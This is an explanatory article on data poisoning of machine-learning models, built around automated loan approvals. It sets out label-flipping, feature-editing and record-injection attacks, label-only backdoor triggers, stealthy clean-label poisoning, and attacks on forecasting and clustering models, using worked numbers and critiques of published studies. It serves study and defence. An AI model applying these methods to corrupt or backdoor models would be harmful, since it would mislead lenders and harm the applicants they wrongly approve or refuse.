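# Label-level, feature-level and instance-level data poisoning: access, cost, transfer, stealth and risk in automated approvals

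## How an approval model learns and what the three families change

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker changes the training set, without touching the model or its computers, and waits for the owner to train on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Later research covers image recognition, malware detection, language processing and the kind of tabular data that hospitals and banks keep.

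Poisoning corrupts the data used to train an automated lender's model, which changes the model for everyone who applies later, at least until the lender retrains it on clean data. In a deployment-time attack, somebody changes the inputs to a finished model. For example, an applicant who understates their debts may get one wrong decision, but the model does not change.

### How a lender's model learns

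To automate approvals, a lender starts with loans it has already made. Each past loan gives one record, also called an instance or sample. A record has features, which are input values such as income, debt ratio or years in the current job, and a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict (repaid or defaulted). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to bring its predictions close to the labels. The lender then picks a cutoff for predicted risk, and software approves applicants who fall below it. Once the new loans have run long enough to show an outcome, they become records too, and the lender trains the model again.

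Upstart, a US company, runs such models for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart (2026) reported in February that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side, and its *2025 Annual Report* puts the training data at over 100 million repayment events. The company revises the model throughout the year. Like any lender, it sees outcomes only for the loans it made (the problem of selective labels), so at the end of 2025 it linked its old applications to similar loans taken elsewhere. Approval models can also be much simpler. The conventional model used for comparison in Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* has seven inputs and was also trained on past loans on the platform.

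The training step does not check whether a record is true. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of records, works out for each one which direction to move the parameters to bring the prediction closer to the label, averages those directions and moves the parameters a short way along the average. Then it takes the next batch. A false record goes into the average just as a true one does, and it often has more influence because records that the model already predicts well contribute little.

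### A lender with eight loans

Real models are too large to follow by hand, so it helps to have one that isn't. Imagine a lender that looks at a single feature, the debt ratio (the percentage of an applicant's income that goes on debt payments), and has eight past loans. The borrowers who repaid had ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ones who defaulted had 60, 70, 80 and 90. Training consists of taking two averages, 25 for the repaid loans and 75 for the defaulted ones, and the model approves anyone below the midpoint between them:

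cutoff = (mean ratio of repaid loans + mean ratio of defaulted loans) / 2 = (25 + 75) / 2 = 50

An applicant at 45 gets the loan and one at 55 doesn't. The cutoff between them is the model's decision boundary, the point where its decision changes. Changing the data can move the cutoff only by moving one of the averages. Raising either average lets riskier applicants in, while lowering either makes the lender turn away people it would have accepted.

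Suppose the lender now approves two applicants, at 35 and 45, and both repay. When it retrains with their records added, the repaid average rises to 30 and the cutoff to 52.5. If the borrower at 45 had defaulted instead, the repaid and defaulted averages would be 27 and 69, and the cutoff 48. The cutoff therefore moves even when the data is honest. This gradual movement over successive rounds of retraining is called drift, and finding it does not prove that someone has attacked the model.

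The toy example is misleading in two ways. First, one record is an eighth of its data, whereas an eighth of Upstart's repayment events would be more than 12 million, and researchers worry about far smaller shares. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired internet domains that the collection pointed to. Second, its single cutoff can only move up or down. A model with many features can change one part of its boundary and leave the rest where it was, and attacks on one particular kind of applicant depend on that.

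### The families in symbols

Write the training set as D, a collection of pairs (x, y) in which x stands for the features and y for the label. The pair (60, defaulted) is one of the toy lender's eight. The division of attacks on D into three families comes from Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI. They describe seventeen subtypes in all, ending with deepfakes that fool identity checks, and begin with these:

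| Family | Change to the data | Example in the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| Label-level | (x, y) becomes (x, y′) | (60, defaulted) becomes (60, repaid) |
| Feature-level | (x, y) becomes (x + d, y) | (60, defaulted) becomes (75, defaulted), so d = 15 |
| Instance-level | D grows by a set P of new pairs | (55, repaid) joins the eight |

Each of these examples raises the cutoff. The poisoning budget is the number of records the attacker changes or adds, or their share of the training set.

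Sosnin and colleagues treat label changes and feature changes as one attack. The attacker may alter up to n records, changing each record's features by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Only labels can change when ε is zero, and only features can change when ν is zero. When both are above zero, the attacker may change the features and label of the same record, a case that falls between the label-level and feature-level definitions. They define the attacker's problem as choosing, from all the altered datasets D̃ that the attacker's access allows, the one that maximises J(M(D̃)), where M is the training procedure and J measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. Whether the attacker can change labels, change features or add records determines which datasets are allowed, but it does not determine J.

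Sosnin and colleagues study worst cases, so the attacker in that formula knows everything about M, including the order in which training processes the records. Someone attacking a bank from outside would know much less. Such an attacker usually trains a surrogate model on similar data, designs the poison using the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the real model. How well the poison does so is called its transferability. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey by Cinà and colleagues of more than 100 papers on poisoning, reports that most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge had used this method.

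### Editing, adding and leaving out

The three-way scheme mixes two questions, which part of a record is false and how the false data gets in. Label-level and feature-level poisoning are named for the false part, while instance-level poisoning is named for adding a whole record, whose label, features or both may be false. Zeng and colleagues also mix the two questions when they define instance-level poisoning as injecting malicious instances "either with specific trigger patterns or with corrupted labels". (A trigger is a pattern in the input, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, to which a poisoned model has learned a fixed response. The learned response is a backdoor.) Separating the questions gives six cases, because the label, the features or both can be false, in either an altered record or an added one.

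| What is false | In an edited record | In an added record |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Label-level | Instance-level |
| The features | Feature-level | Instance-level |
| Both | No family, going by the definitions | Instance-level |

Attacks that change both the features and the labels of existing records are common, but they have no family of their own. Zeng and colleagues class a 2025 study by Kutbi as instance-level, though they describe its attack as an edit to the features and labels of existing records. Kutbi put small patches on selected training photographs of faces and gave them all the same label. Zeng and colleagues also class as instance-level a 2025 recommender-system attack by Chen and colleagues, which adds new user interactions without changing existing data. One of the two label-level examples, a 2025 study by Kure and colleagues, tested replacing whole images alongside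 flipping labels, and replacing an image changes its features.

The definition also includes a purpose, which is to make the model give the attacker's preferred output "whenever inputs contain the same trigger". But one of the family's four examples, by Zhan and colleagues, has no trigger and works by shifting the decision boundary a little in every round of retraining.

This difference in classification matters because it changes the risk rating. Zeng and colleagues rate the systemic risk of label-level poisoning as medium and that of instance-level poisoning as very high. The same false "repaid" label would therefore get a medium rating if someone writes it over an old record and a very high rating if it arrives with a new one. Vassilev and colleagues would call it label flipping either way. Two assessors, each working from one of these documents, could disagree about the name and urgency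 of the same incident.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, made nearly the same division a year earlier, into label modification, input modification and data modification. Data modification is their explicit catch-all for combined changes to features and labels and for wholly fabricated records, and they place most backdoor attacks there. Kutbi's photographs fit this division better, although it still puts edited and invented records in the same category. Zhao and colleagues use "single-instance attack" for poisoning that aims at one particular target, whatever form the poison takes, so the term does not mean instance-level poisoning.

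For a defender, whether the attacker edits or adds data matters mostly because the two require different access. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) says that an attacker who has not breached the defender's database can normally only add new data, not change existing data. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) also separates data injection from data modification, and it classes label flipping as modification. A lender therefore looks at who can write to its stored records if it is worried about edits, and at who can become a borrower if it is worried about additions. This distinction does not fully hold in lending, because an outside supplier with upstream access, the ability to write to data before it reaches the training set, can alter a value without breaking into anything.

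Neither of the two surveys has a class for deleted records, but more theoretical work does. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists insertion, deletion and modification as separate powers, and notes that deleting k records and inserting k others amounts to modifying k. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses the names injection, elimination and substitution for the same powers. Deletion matters to a lender because it can move the cutoff without leaving a false record. If the toy lender's file loses (60, defaulted), the average for defaulted loans rises to 80 and the cutoff to 52.5. Checking the seven remaining records against the original paperwork would find no errors, but counting them would show that one is missing.

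### Sorting by goal

An older way to sort poisoning is by what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues, whose March 2025 edition is the current NIST taxonomy, take their inspiration from Cinà and colleagues' framework and distinguish availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning. (They add model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly.)

Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance across all applicants, so a lender's model would refuse sound ones and approve bad ones. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks usually detectable with ordinary performance measures like accuracy and recall. A lender can test the model on old loans straight away, but it has to wait months or years to learn how accurate the model was about new ones.

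Targeted poisoning changes the decision for a handful of chosen inputs, so overall accuracy barely changes. Subpopulation attacks are broader, but narrower than attacks that damage the model generally. They target everyone who shares certain features, such as self-employed applicants in one region. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can mount them on tabular data by flipping labels, and that the number of poisoned records needed is small and proportional to the size of the group. Subpopulation attacks probably apply most directly to credit, where groups of applicants are easy to identify by their features.

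Backdoor poisoning trains a model to respond to a trigger. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that get the output the attacker wants, and by the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. The attacker needs control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) classify attacks mainly by whether they target training alone or both training and testing. Needing both helps the defender somewhat, because someone has to submit an application that carries the trigger, which gives the defender a second chance to notice it.

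The family an attack belongs to doesn't determine its goal. Label flips scattered at random do general damage, while the same number concentrated on one group of borrowers can hurt that group even though the overall performance figures still look good. A lender that identifies the family therefore knows where to look for the attacker's point of entry, but not which of its measurements, if any, would show the harm.

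### Sorting by whether the label fits

Poisoning attacks can also be divided by whether a poisoned record's label looks right. *SAGE* separates label-flipping attacks from clean-label attacks, which alter the features but keep the original labels, and considers clean-label attacks stealthier because each poisoned example still agrees with its label. Vassilev and colleagues treat the same distinction as a limit on the attacker. Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who cannot control the labels, as in malware detection, where outsiders can submit files but antivirus tools label them. Lending is somewhat similar because the borrower's payments determine the label, rather than an annotator.

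Both Sosnin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues equate clean-label attacks with feature-level poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* adds the condition that the change be slight enough for the record to keep its meaning as well as its label. Without that condition, the term would no longer serve its purpose, because a record can keep its original label and still look odd, as when someone changes the toy lender's (20, repaid) to (85, repaid). An added record can also be clean-label, even if no one has altered a feature, as long as an inspector would accept its label.

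Much of the clean-label research uses photographs, where anybody can see that a picture of a dog is mislabeled "cat". But an inspector of loan records can't tell from a loan's features whether it was repaid. Some borrowers with a debt ratio of 20 lose their jobs and default, and some at 80 repay, so a flipped label may look ordinary. To catch it, the inspector has to check the payment history. An added record will pass even that check if somebody really took out the loan and repaid it.

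## Label-level poisoning: changing recorded outcomes

Suppose somebody rewrites the toy lender's (60, defaulted) as (60, repaid). The repaid loans now have debt ratios of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60, averaging 32, and the defaulted ones have 70, 80 and 90, averaging 80. The cutoff moves from 50 to 56, and the lender starts approving applicants with a debt ratio of 55, whom it used to refuse.

Changing one label moves a loan from one group to the other. This changes both averages, so it shifts the cutoff further than deleting the record would. Relabeling the default at 60 raises the cutoff by 6 points, while relabeling the one at 90 raises it by 4, so the borderline default is more useful to the attacker. That order comes from the toy example's averaging rule. In many real models, a wrong label far from the boundary has a larger effect, because the model predicts it so badly.

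### Random flips and chosen flips

The simplest attack is to flip labels at random, which requires no knowledge of the model. This achieves little against the toy lender because the average change in the cutoff across the eight possible flips is zero. A random flip is as likely to change a repaid loan as a defaulted one, and relabeling a repaid loan as a default lowers the cutoff by 4 to 6 points.

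Much the same cancelling happens in bigger models. Suppose 5% of labels flip at random in each direction, and consider a group of similar applicants of whom a share q really default. The share of recorded defaults in that group becomes

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

which is above one half exactly when q is. A model that has plenty of data and simply picks the likelier outcome will therefore decide as it did before. Lenders usually refuse people well before default becomes the likelier outcome, though. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10% would now turn away groups whose true risk is only 5.6%. Random flips would cost that lender good customers, but they wouldn't get a bad loan approved.

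An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make all the flips push the model in the same direction. Goldblum and colleagues trace the comparison between random and chosen flips to 2011, when Biggio and colleagues tested both on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. The chosen flips worked even against versions trained to tolerate bad labels.

### Flipping the least profitable trades

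The financial example of chosen flips in Zeng and colleagues' survey comes from *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022). Their model was a small neural network that used 30 days of Google's share price to predict whether to buy or sell. Whether buying or selling was correct depended on the price two weeks later. They trained the model on prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on later prices, up to 2018.

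To choose which labels to flip, they trained a clean model and ran a trading simulation on its training data. They ranked the 30-day windows by profit, swapped "buy" and "sell" on the worst 10%, and trained a new model on the result. They chose 10% because about that share of the windows lost disproportionately large amounts. A window loses money when the clean model trades in the wrong direction, so the false label matches the mistake, and the new model learns to repeat it.

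Zeng and colleagues describe this selection rule correctly but wrongly report that the flips increased losses by more than 130%. The clean model ended the simulation with a profit of $2,748 and the poisoned one with a loss of $915. That drop is 133% of the original profit, which is probably where the survey's number comes from. The paper also uses "loss" for the error that training tries to minimize, which rose by 119%, from 2.65 to 5.8.

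The experiment is also more limited than the survey suggests. It covers one company's shares, and Gallagher and colleagues did not compare their attack with flipping a random 10% of labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from choosing the labels carefully. Retraining alone seems to change the error a lot. The clean model's error was 4.95 in the paper's other experiments and 2.65 in this one, which Gallagher and colleagues attribute to new random starting values. That is a difference of 2.3 without any attack, compared with the 3.15 they attribute to the poison.

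A more useful result for a lender is that accuracy fell only slightly while the profit disappeared. Accuracy gives every trade equal weight, however much money is at stake. Loans also differ in size, so a lender that tracks only accuracy could miss flipped labels concentrated on its largest loans.

### Random flips in fraud records

The survey relies on *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) for its evidence on random flips. Kure and colleagues trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, on a dataset of one million insurance claims. After they flipped 5% of the labels, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, and recall, the share of fraudulent claims that the model caught, fell from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that random flips can do damage comparable to chosen ones, with less computation. But the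 two experiments used different datasets, models and measures of damage, so they can't establish whether the damage is comparable.

The fraud experiment also has internal problems. By the calculation above, 5% random flips should barely change the decisions of a model trained on a million records, so a collapse this large needs explaining. The test labels may have been wrong as well. Kure and colleagues describe a workflow that poisons the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, many of the "fraudulent" claims in the test set were honest claims with flipped labels, and a model that correctly passed them would have been scored as wrong. If fraud made up about one claim in 18, this effect alone would have cut measured recall from 88% to 47% without the model getting any worse.

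Flipped test labels would not explain everything, because they would have left precision (the share of flagged claims that are really fraudulent) nearly unchanged, but it also fell, from 0.79 to 0.38. Kure and colleagues do not give the number of fraudulent claims, and their other figures imply inconsistent fraud rates. For the clean model, the reported precision, recall and false alarm rate fit a dataset with about 2% fraud, while the reported accuracy implies about 20%. For the poisoned model, the corresponding rates are about 3.5% and 45%. They also describe the attack both as flipping 5% of the fraud and non-fraud labels and as flipping 5% of the fraud labels. The second version would hardly alter the balance between the classes, yet they report that the balance changed significantly.

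The image experiment by Kure and colleagues has a similar difficulty. They poisoned pictures of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, and overall accuracy fell by 27 points. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test pictures, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 20 points. At least 7 points of the drop must have come from the other eight classes, and they don't explain why accuracy fell there.

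Other measurements of random forests gave quite different results. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families and randomly flipped 10% to 100% of the labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

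| Study | Data | Possible labels | Labels flipped | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kure and colleagues | Insurance claims | 2 | 5% | Down 22.7 points |
| Bhargava and Stamp | Malware | 7 | 10% to 100% | Falls almost in a straight line until about 60% |
| *Empirical Evaluation* | Digits | 10 | 5% | Down 0.55 points |
| *Empirical Evaluation* | Digits | 10 | 20% | Down 0.75 points |
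| *Empirical Evaluation* | Clothing | 10 | 20% | Down 0.2 points |

The malware forest started at about 98%. Even if its linear decline had reached zero at 60% of labels flipped, each 5% of flips would have lowered the score by only about 8 points. The decline in the fraud experiment is nearly three times as steep as that.

In their introduction, Bhargava and Stamp describe flipping test labels, but in their method section they describe flipping training labels. The results suggest they flipped training labels, because their support vector machine kept nearly all of its accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. It could not have done so if it had been scored against a test set with mostly wrong labels.

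That 60% should not reassure a lender, however. With seven families, flipping 60% of the labels at random leaves 40% of each family correctly labeled and puts roughly 10% in each of the six wrong families, so the correct label is still the most common. A loan has only two possible labels, repaid and defaulted, so randomly flipping half of the labels removes all the information they carry.

It is harder to explain why the forest declined steadily on malware but hardly at all on images. Decision trees can keep splitting the data until they isolate single records, including mislabeled ones, and how far they go depends on their settings. Voting among the trees then cancels some of these errors. The difference between the two results may come from this process or from the data. The ranking of models by robustness seems to vary across datasets. The support vector machine was much more robust than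 the forest on malware, but the two linear models declined more than the forest on both image collections. On digits, for instance, logistic regression lost 2.4 points when 5% of the labels were flipped.

### How many labels one decision takes

These experiments all measure general damage, but a loan applicant cares about one decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an applicant who poisons the training data to get their own loan approved. The attacker can change only labels. They know that the victim uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, but they don't know how the victim trains it.

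They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training record and also gives the target the decision the attacker wants. For an applicant to the toy lender at 65, the robustness is 1, because once the default at 60 is relabeled as repaid, a cutoff at 66 would fit all eight records and approve the applicant. The definition requires only that such a classifier exist. The lender's own training would still set the cutoff at 56 after the change and refuse the applicant.

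Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the data grows. Instead, they compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add these minimums. The sum can't exceed the true number because a classifier that meets the conditions for the whole set also meets them for every part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target to the data, labeled as the attacker wishes, and train a classifier on the result. If it gives the target the wanted decision, they count the original records it gets wrong, since flipping exactly those labels would make the data agree with the classifier.

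One of Gupta and colleagues' 15 datasets holds 11,200 loan records. Across 2,800 target applicants, the lower bound averaged 111 label changes (1% of the records) and the upper bound averaged 3,548 (32%). When they made the changes behind the upper bound and retrained the model, the target got the intended decision 93% of the time.

An older tool, which knows the victim's model and training method, needed only 42 changes on average, under 0.4% of the records rather than a third of them. It found a set of changes for 60% of the applicants, and retraining on those changes produced the wanted decision 46% of the time. The average of 42 is below the lower bound of 111. Part of the gap may come from averaging over different applicants, but the definition of robustness matters too. It requires the classifier to fit every record, so the count includes all the loans that no linear rule would get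 right anyway. If the toy lender's file also held a default at 45 and a repaid loan at 55, no single cutoff could fit all ten records, and the robustness would be at least 1 even for an applicant whom the lender already approves. Real loan data contain many such exceptions, so the large numbers partly measure how badly a linear rule describes borrowers and don't show that an attacker would need thousands of flips.

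The same study has some of the clearer evidence that it matters which labels are flipped. On census data, Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels behind the upper bound, plus either the same number or three times as many others chosen at random. The extra flips sharply reduced overall accuracy but did not make the target's decision any more likely to change.

### Backdoors through labels alone

Label changes alone can plant a backdoor, so a developer who controls the training pictures is not necessarily safe. Backdoor attacks usually put a trigger into some training pictures and relabel them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents a method that instead searches for label changes that push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on pictures containing the trigger would. The trained model then responds to the trigger, even though no training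 picture contained it.

On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels made the model classify 99.4% of trucks as deer when the images carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points. Simpler ways of choosing the labels, including relabeling random trucks as deer, needed about ten times as many changes. The two financial studies don't allow this kind of direct comparison between chosen and random flips on the same data and model. The attack's success also depended on the trigger. With one that altered only three pixels, 1,500 flips produced a success rate of 30%.

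Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips and got 99.7% with the wave pattern. A second trigger reached only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original, but they put a patch in one corner of the picture, whereas Jha and colleagues used all four. In an attack meant to make the model classify dogs as cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to dogs and 1,499 of the 1,500 were changed to "cat", although the method doesn't require such concentration. Removing suspicious labels eliminated the backdoor for one pair of classes and left about a quarter of its effect on three others.

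Later work also lets the attacker choose the trigger. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for features that already occur in some of the pictures and use them as triggers. This brings the drop in ordinary accuracy below 1%. The method also works on models that predict a number instead of a class, as a model of a borrower's expected loss would.

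All three of these studies used images. In a loan file, the trigger would have to be something like an unusual combination of feature values, and nobody in this line of work has shown how many labels an attacker would need to change. The attack might be easier than with photographs, since a table has far fewer features and an attacker could pick a combination that some past borrowers really had. Marking those borrowers' defaults as repaid would then be close to a subpopulation attack, except that future applicants could choose to join the group by filling in their forms to match. The attacker would not need to change any features in the training data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) mentions someone in roughly that position, an employee of a data provider who can edit the label fields but cannot access the systems that produce the features.

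## Feature-level poisoning: changing input values

If someone changes the debt ratio on one of the toy lender's defaulted loans from 60 to 80 and leaves every label alone, the defaulted loans have ratios of 70, 80, 80 and 90. Their average rises from 75 to 80, which raises the cutoff from 50 to 52.5, just as deleting the loan did.

Raising any of the eight ratios by d raises one of the two averages by d/4 and therefore the cutoff by d/8, whether or not the borrower repaid. Relabeling the default at 60 moved the cutoff by 6 points. To match that with one feature edit, the attacker would have to add 48 to a ratio, which would take the loan at 60 to 108. Changing a label is therefore more powerful than changing a ratio in this file. But the edited record looks ordinary, because it describes a heavily indebted borrower who defaulted, which is more typical than the original record.

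In a model with many features, such edits can also change how much the model relies on each one. If an attacker makes the debt ratios of good and bad borrowers overlap, the ratio becomes less informative, and the trained model gives more weight to another feature, such as income.

Zeng and colleagues base their account of feature-level poisoning on two studies, neither of which fits the definition well. One attacks a price-forecasting model that is already trained, and the other is about clustering, which has no labels to leave unchanged.

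### Falsifying the history behind a forecast

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, consider a forecaster who predicts each value in a series as a weighted sum of the last few values. This is an autoregressive model, and its order is the number of past values it uses. Their running example has order 2, with a weight of 0.5 on the latest value and −0.6 on the one before. If Monday's value was 1 and Tuesday's was 2, the forecasts are:

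Wednesday = 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

Thursday = 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1.0

Friday = 0.5 × (−1.0) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

Thursday's forecast uses Wednesday's, and Friday's uses both, so a false value in the history affects all three. Here is what happens if somebody reports Tuesday's value as 3:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday (forecast) | Thursday (forecast) | Friday (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
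| True history | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.74 |
| False history | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −1.215 |

Adding 1 to Tuesday changes the forecasts by 0.5, −0.35 and −0.475. Adding 1 to Monday would change them by −0.6, −0.3 and 0.21. The model is linear, so the effects of several edits add up.

In this example, the recursion only spreads small edits out, although Zeng and colleagues say it amplifies them. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford used only stationary models in their synthetic tests. These models produce series whose average and variability stay the same over time. An edit's effect on such a model's forecasts can grow for a few steps but must eventually die away.

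The attacker wants the forecasts to come close to a target series t. Write f for the honest forecasts, δ for the list of changes to past values, and A for the table of effects just described, so that the forecasts after the attack are f + Aδ. The attacker then solves

minimize (f + Aδ − t)ᵀ W (f + Aδ − t), subject to limits on δ

where W says how much each day matters. The quantity to minimize is quadratic in δ and the limits are linear, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. The limits depend on the attacker. Someone who inflates a website's traffic with hijacked computers can add only so many visits a day and can't remove real ones. A trader who has a store of some commodity faces a limit on the total. A paper mill that distorts its own electricity use has no fixed limit, but the distortion costs money, and in that case a formula gives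 the best attack directly.

The attacker cannot produce every target forecast. Friday's forecast is always 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's, so if Wednesday's is 1 and Thursday's is 10, Friday's must be 4.4 and cannot be 10.

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford tested the method on US natural-gas prices from 2014, using a model of order 5 to forecast ten days. One simulated attacker wanted spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only raise past prices, by at most 0.1 in total. The first attacker got both spikes. The second got the later dip but missed the earlier one, which changes outside these limits could have produced. The 0.1 limit is an amount of money, in the same units as the spikes. Zeng and colleagues give it as 10%, but it is not a tenth of the records or of the price.

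The attacker has to know the model, which may be easier than it sounds. Someone who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1.0 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2, can work out both weights from two equations. The attacker may not need the exact solution either. A cruder attacker, who adjusts the latest value first and then works backward, did clearly worse across 1,000 random models but came close to the best possible result on the gas prices, where the gap shrank as the limits tightened.

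The attack doesn't change the weights, which remain 0.5 and −0.6, or whatever the forecaster fitted earlier. This makes it a deployment-time attack despite the paper's title, and *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier work that way. Zeng and colleagues classify it as a training-time attack, although they describe the model as "fixed and known" in their summary. The equivalent in lending is an applicant who submits false bank statements.

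### When the forecaster fits the model again

However, if the forecaster keeps the false prices and later fits new weights to them, they become poisoned training data. The 2019 paper studies this case, using the example of an owner negotiating the sale of a company to a buyer who forecasts profits from past quarters. The owner can shift sales or costs between quarters, perhaps legally, so that the buyer learns a model that predicts growth.

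This attack has two optimizations, one inside the other. The buyer turns the reported series v + δ into a table of features X and a list of targets y, and fits the weights θ* by least squares. The owner chooses δ in the knowledge that the buyer will do this:

minimize ½‖θ* − θ_target‖² over the allowed δ,

where θ* minimizes ½‖Xθ − y‖², and X and y come from v + δ

Every change to the series changes the fitted weights, so the owner has to solve this in steps. The method starts from a small random change to the series and fits the model. It then calculates how the weights would respond to a slight change in each value, moves the series in the direction that helps the owner, scales the change back if it exceeds the budget, and fits the model again. By the chain rule, the response is the product of how the training table depends on the original series and how the weights depend on the table.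 An attacker can therefore also account for a defender's preprocessing, such as adding powers of a feature, if the attacker knows what it is.

Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues tested the attack only on synthetic data, using 100 series of 100 values and models of order 7. In the easiest group, the target weights were at a distance of 1.294 from the unpoisoned weights. With the smallest budget, an edit of total length 0.25, the attacker's average loss was 0.393. The loss is half the squared distance to the target, so the remaining distance was about 0.89 and the attack brought the weights about 0.41 closer. They report a movement of 0.911 because they subtracted the loss itself from the initial distance. The corrected effect is still large, since the edit was at most about 2.5% of the typical length of the whole series. A budget eight times larger brought the weights only about 0.12 closer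 than the smallest one did.

### One value as both feature and label

Take a series a, b, c, d, e, f and a model of order 2. The forecaster turns the six values into four training records:

| Target | Features |
|---|---|
| f | e, d |
| e | d, **c** |
| d | **c**, b |
| **c** | b, a |

The target serves as the label. Changing c alters the features of two records and the target of a third, so this single edit is both feature-level and label-level poisoning.

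The two effects can work against each other. In the series 8, 4, 2, 1, each value is half the one before, and a model of order 1 learns a weight of 0.5. Suppose an attacker changes the 4 to 5. Altering only the target in the first record would raise the weight to 0.60, and altering only the feature in the second record would lower it to 0.47. The change alters both, so the fitted weight is 0.56. An attacker who considered only one effect would misjudge the result. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues therefore could not use earlier attacks on regression, which changed either the features or the targets but not both.

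Training windows overlap much more when a forecasting model uses more time steps. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model reads L past steps and predicts H future ones, an edit k steps long enters L + H + k − 1 training windows. For the series above, that is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3 windows. With 12 steps of history and 12 of forecast, as in the paper's experiments, a single false value enters 24.

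Backdoors in forecasting models depend on this overlap. The attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) writes a trigger into one stretch of the training series and the desired forecast into a later stretch. It fits none of the families defined here because it changes both features and labels in existing data. Obioma and colleagues prove that, for a model trained to minimize squared error, the backdoor shifts the forecast by exactly the average change the attacker made to the targets that follow the trigger, so leaving those targets unchanged creates no backdoor.

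Lenders have a version of this problem even if they never forecast a time series. A default is the label on an old loan and also part of the credit history in the borrower's next application. Someone who erases the default from a shared source changes a label in one record and a feature in another.

### Merging clusters

*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024), the second study behind this family, attacks clustering, which groups similar records without using labels. A bank might use clustering to find accounts that move money in similar ways. The attack changes a small share of the records so that the groups come out differently. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues tested it on images and newsgroup posts, and the application to finance is an extrapolation by Zeng and colleagues.

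The toy lender's debt ratios show why this can work. They run from 10 to 40 and from 60 to 90, in steps of 10. Single linkage joins groups by their nearest members. If it joins any two records less than 15 apart, it finds two groups, because of the gap between 40 and 60. Changing the 90 to 50 makes the ratios run from 10 to 80 without a gap, so the method finds one group. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN and its successor HDBSCAN\*, which find crowded regions separated by emptier ones, have a similar weakness. Complete linkage compares the farthest members of two groups instead, so it can still split the altered ratios between 40 and 50.

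Zeng and colleagues recommend Sonic for "black-box" settings, where the attacker can't see inside the target. Its search needs only the clustering algorithm's output, but Villani and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm's internals. The attacker also needs a copy of the records they can't change, because the attack starts by clustering them.

Sonic looks for the best changes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better ones. Each candidate is a set of changes to the records under the attacker's control. In every round, Sonic applies a candidate, clusters the data again and compares the new groups with the original ones. Its score is

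AMI(original groups, new groups) + 0.1 × (number of values changed)

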